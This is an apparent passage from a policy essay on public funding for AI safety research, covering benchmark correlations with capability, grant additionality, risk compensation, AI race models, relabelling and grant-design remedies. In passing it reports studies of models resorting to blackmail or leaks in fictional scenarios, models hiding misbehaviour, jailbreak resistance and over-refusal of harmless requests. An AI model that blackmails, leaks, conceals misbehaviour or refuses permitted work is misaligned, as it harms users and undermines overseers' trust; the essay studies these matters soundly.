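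*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely safety tests track general ability. It combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into the single ability score that best captured the differences between the models. This score explained about 71% of the variation. The paper then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on this score and their ranking on each safety test, which is 1 if the two rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

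| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Calibration error | States confidence that matches its accuracy | 0.20 |
| GCG | Resists automated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
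| Biosecurity questions | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety tests that Ren and colleagues studied mostly measured general ability. A company could build a larger model, quote its higher scores on these tests and present ordinary progress as safety progress, a practice they call safetywashing.

Those models are now old, but newer work finds a similar pattern. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 56 tests on 53 models. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to scores on tests of ability than to one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the relation was strongly negative, so more capable models tended to do worse. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a funder that pays for better refusals should ask for both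 refusal rates.

General ability does little to make a model behave well. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to use dangerous abilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between ability and safety. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues found that knowledge scores correlated with success at ordinary agent tasks (0.60) but barely with resistance to jailbreaks (0.08). Knowledge scores also correlated negatively with good behaviour in fictional scenarios where models could resort to blackmail or leaks (−0.44), though the correlation weakened to −0.16 when they added newer models. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a set of scenarios about human rights, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on safety.

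### How a funder could use the correlation

Suppose two teams each ask for $1 million and promise to raise a test score from 60 to 78 within two years, one on TruthfulQA and the other on resistance to automated jailbreaks. The funder plots existing models' scores against their general ability and estimates what the next generation will score without special effort.

For TruthfulQA, where the correlation is 0.81, the forecast score without the grant might be 75, so the grant would add only 3 of the promised 18 points. For jailbreaks the relation is weak, so the funder assumes the score would stay at 60 and credits the grant with all 18. If 18 extra points are worth $3 to outsiders per dollar of additional work, e is 0.5 for the TruthfulQA project and 3 for the jailbreak project.

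Let a be 0.8 and the cost of public funds 0.3 for both projects. Customers like truthful models, so p might be 0.5 for the truthfulness project and 0.2 for the jailbreak project. The first then loses 30 cents per dollar of government spending, and the second gains $1.46.

The correlation compares different models, so it doesn't show whether the project will make AI more capable. To find out, the funder can require the team to apply its method to one fixed model and measure general ability before and after. The jailbreak project would still pass unless the harm from any spillover exceeded about $1.80 per dollar of additional work. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers have often dropped such practices when nobody enforced them, so the grant contract should include this check.

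A funder also needs enough models for the comparison. Wang and colleagues at first found a strong trade-off between two safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

The balance may shift as AI takes over more of the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that automation may speed up capabilities work more than safety work, because safety is harder to measure and models may hide their misbehaviour. A small spillover could then matter more than it does now, because AI systems would turn it into further advances more quickly.

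### Safer products, riskier use

In "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation" (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that people drive less carefully when their cars protect them better. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths in the United States would be 20% higher without the safety devices that the law required. Peltzman concluded that the law had not reduced deaths. Some of the data suggested that it had saved people inside cars but caused more pedestrian deaths.

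Later studies have mostly found a smaller effect. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat belts reduced road deaths in the United States, though by less than the regulator had estimated, and found no significant evidence that people who wore them drove more carelessly. In 2007 Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit found that NASCAR drivers took more risks as their cars became safer, but not enough to cancel the benefit.

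The same reasoning applies to AI agents. If a safeguard halves the harm an agent does per task, total harm falls unless people give agents at least twice as many tasks. If it prevents 90% of the harm, use would have to grow at least tenfold to cancel the gain. Growth on that scale is easier to imagine for AI agents than for driving, since one person can run hundreds of agents but drive only one car at a time.

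A worse case, like that of Peltzman's pedestrians, is a safeguard that protects the user and leaves strangers exposed. Suppose that 1,000 tasks cause losses of $4 to an agent's owner and $1 to strangers. A subsidised safeguard removes $3 of the owner's loss, so the owner triples the agent's workload. The owner now loses $3 and strangers lose $3, so total losses rise from $5 to $6. The strangers' extra $2 belongs in h. The extra work may still be worth it, but the case for a subsidy is much weaker than it looks if we assume that use stays constant.

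Safeguards already lead to wider use. For example, stronger classifiers let Anthropic open Fable 5.2 to the general public. This is good for users and may be good overall, if the classifiers work as well as the company believes. Hendrycks and Mazeika concede that safety research could create a false sense of security and lead companies to release models too early.

### Subsidies in a race

Competition between AI developers can produce a similar effect. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models laboratories that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a laboratory's chance of winning the market, and safety work lowers the risk of a disaster that harms every laboratory. The paper varies the price of computing power for both uses, not the price of safety work alone.

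In the model, a more capable system is usually harder to make safe. If a laboratory doubles the computing power it puts into both uses, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

2^(α − θβ)

α measures how quickly safety improves with computing power, β does the same for performance, and θ measures how much each gain in performance sets safety back. Let α and β both be 0.5, and suppose that two laboratories each start with odds of 9 to 1. If θ is 1.5, doubling lowers each laboratory's odds to about 7.6 to 1, and the chance that at least one causes a disaster rises from 19% to 22%. If θ is 0.5, that chance falls to about 16%. For identical laboratories, cheaper computing power makes disaster more likely whenever θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and colleagues note that researchers know much less about how safety grows with computing power than about how performance does.

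A subsidy reserved for safety work may still increase capability research. A laboratory with 100 units of computing power might use 10 for safety and 90 for capability research. If the government gives it 5 more units reserved for safety, the laboratory can move 5 of its own safety units to capability research. Safety work then stays at 10 units while capability research rises to 95.

In the model, a very large subsidy to a single laboratory makes disaster unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the winner can be careful without falling behind. A small subsidy can increase the danger by intensifying the race. The model leaves out what customers would lose if only one supplier remained.

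*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares more safety work with a slower race. It models three laboratories racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The risk of catastrophe at full speed, 75%, comes from a published scenario. If every laboratory raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall to about 54%. A common limit on how much each may spend on capability research would cut it to about 4%, mainly by lengthening the race from 18 months to 69.

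A fall from 75% to 54% would still be an enormous benefit, so Gan's model is not a case against safety funding, but it does suggest that such funding cannot replace limits on speed. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions, including that five times the computing power produces safety knowledge only about 1.6 times as fast.

Progress on safety might even remove a reason to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety improves at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only while the leading company's technology is ahead of safety. In a game of this kind, according to Gan, companies may race for ever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. A subsidy that lowers the risk could therefore weaken the fear that restrains them. It is unclear whether the total danger would then rise, because no government can change the rate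 of safety progress in this model.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the idea that competition encourages risk. Participants could choose unsafe development, which was faster and paid more but could wipe out their gains. They chose it often, even when the personal risk could reach 90%, and those who were behind chose it more than those who were ahead. A subsidy that pushes one company ahead might therefore make its rivals more reckless. Companies may behave differently from people playing a simple game, because they have lawyers, customers and a reputation to protect. Even so, funding universities and public institutes looks safer than funding one competitor, because their published results can reach every laboratory at once.

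### Relabelling

A subsidy for safety also makes it profitable to label ordinary work as safety work. Ren and colleagues describe researchers who present capability work as safety research to appeal to grant-makers. They also say that people tend to accept whatever a safety team or a famous safety researcher publishes as safety research. Companies face a similar temptation when they report test results. Desai and colleagues found that many recent commercial releases report only one bias test, BBQ accuracy, which ranks models in much the same order as reasoning tests do.

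When a tax break depends on a label, people can claim it by relabelling what they already do. Many American states give tax credits to angel investors, who put their own money into young companies. Howell and others found that the credits raised the number of angel investments by about 18% but created no detectable increase in new high-tech companies or jobs. Part of the increase came from informal stakes, often held by insiders or the founder's family, that investors now labelled "angel" investments. A tax credit for AI safety research would encourage companies to relabel existing research in the same way. If a company with a $1 billion research budget relabelled 5% of it, a 20% credit would pay the company $10 million and produce no new research.

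### Why officials choose badly

Buchanan's later work helped found public choice theory, which assumes that politicians and officials respond to their own incentives just as companies do. A $100 million programme costs each of 150 million taxpayers about 67 cents, so few of them will follow it, but ten companies that could each receive $10 million will follow it closely and lobby for it. AI Forge has this problem in a mild form, since eight leading AI companies helped choose its research challenges.

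Wallsten shows how this can distort a programme even when nobody is corrupt. Under its rules, officials had to choose projects with commercial potential, the standard a private investor would use. Government reviewers judged the programme by how many funded products reached the market, and criticised the Department of Defense because too few of its projects did. An official who wanted a good review had reason to fund projects that would have succeeded without public money. By 1998, 24 companies had each won more than 100 awards, and one had won almost 600.

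Officials can also define research problems too narrowly. The US Air Force ran two kinds of competition for research awards. One asked for solutions to narrow problems, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft, and the other let companies propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. Howell and others found that winning an open competition increased later patenting, venture capital and the chance that the military adopted the technology, while winning a narrow one had no measurable effect. AI Forge might therefore gain from an open call alongside its list of challenges. But the Air Force was the customer and knew whether a product worked. No customer does this for strangers whom an AI system might harm, so an open call for safety research needs a stricter check on who benefits.

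Doing nothing doesn't avoid the problem either, because companies also lobby against safety rules. Howell's study of energy grants shows that officials can run a useful programme, and concludes that design matters more than the amount of money.

### Remedies

The NIH procedure leaves individual officials little room for favouritism because independent panels set the ranking and the institutes must follow it. Experts can still favour their own fields, so a panel on AI safety should include people from outside the field and exclude anyone whose employer could gain.

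The procedure also lets a funder measure additionality. Wallsten supports a proposal by the economist Adam Jaffe to award some grants at random. A funder with 100 applications could fund the best 20, draw ten winners by lot from the next 20, and track what happens to both winners and losers. If six of the ten losers find money elsewhere and do the work anyway, additionality for the winners is probably about 0.4. Ten is a small sample, so the funder would have to combine results from several rounds. More simply, the funder could publish the names and scores of applicants who narrowly missed out, so anyone can check what became of their projects.

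Prizes reward results regardless of how the work is labelled, but the test has to be hard to cheat. Wang and colleagues examined R-Judge, which asks a model to sort records of AI agents' behaviour into safe and unsafe. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" gets a headline score of 0.69, beating five of the 21 models they tested. A prize based on that score could go to a program that detects nothing. Averaging accuracy on safe and unsafe records fixes this, because the same program would score 0.5, no better than guessing.

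Publication makes relabelling harder, because other researchers can see what the money bought. Full publication is unrealistic for work inside companies, so Chan and colleagues propose that governments collect confidential figures on how companies divide their computing power and how far AI has automated research, perhaps publishing only industry totals. A company that called half of its training runs safety research would then have to defend that claim to officials who could compare it with its rivals' figures.

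Wallsten doubts that politicians will accept rigorous evaluation, because supporters fear it will show that a programme is useless and opponents fear it will show that the programme works. Both sides may find it easier to agree before the first grant is awarded, when nobody knows who will win one or what the results will be, so the law that creates the programme should include the lottery and the publication rules.
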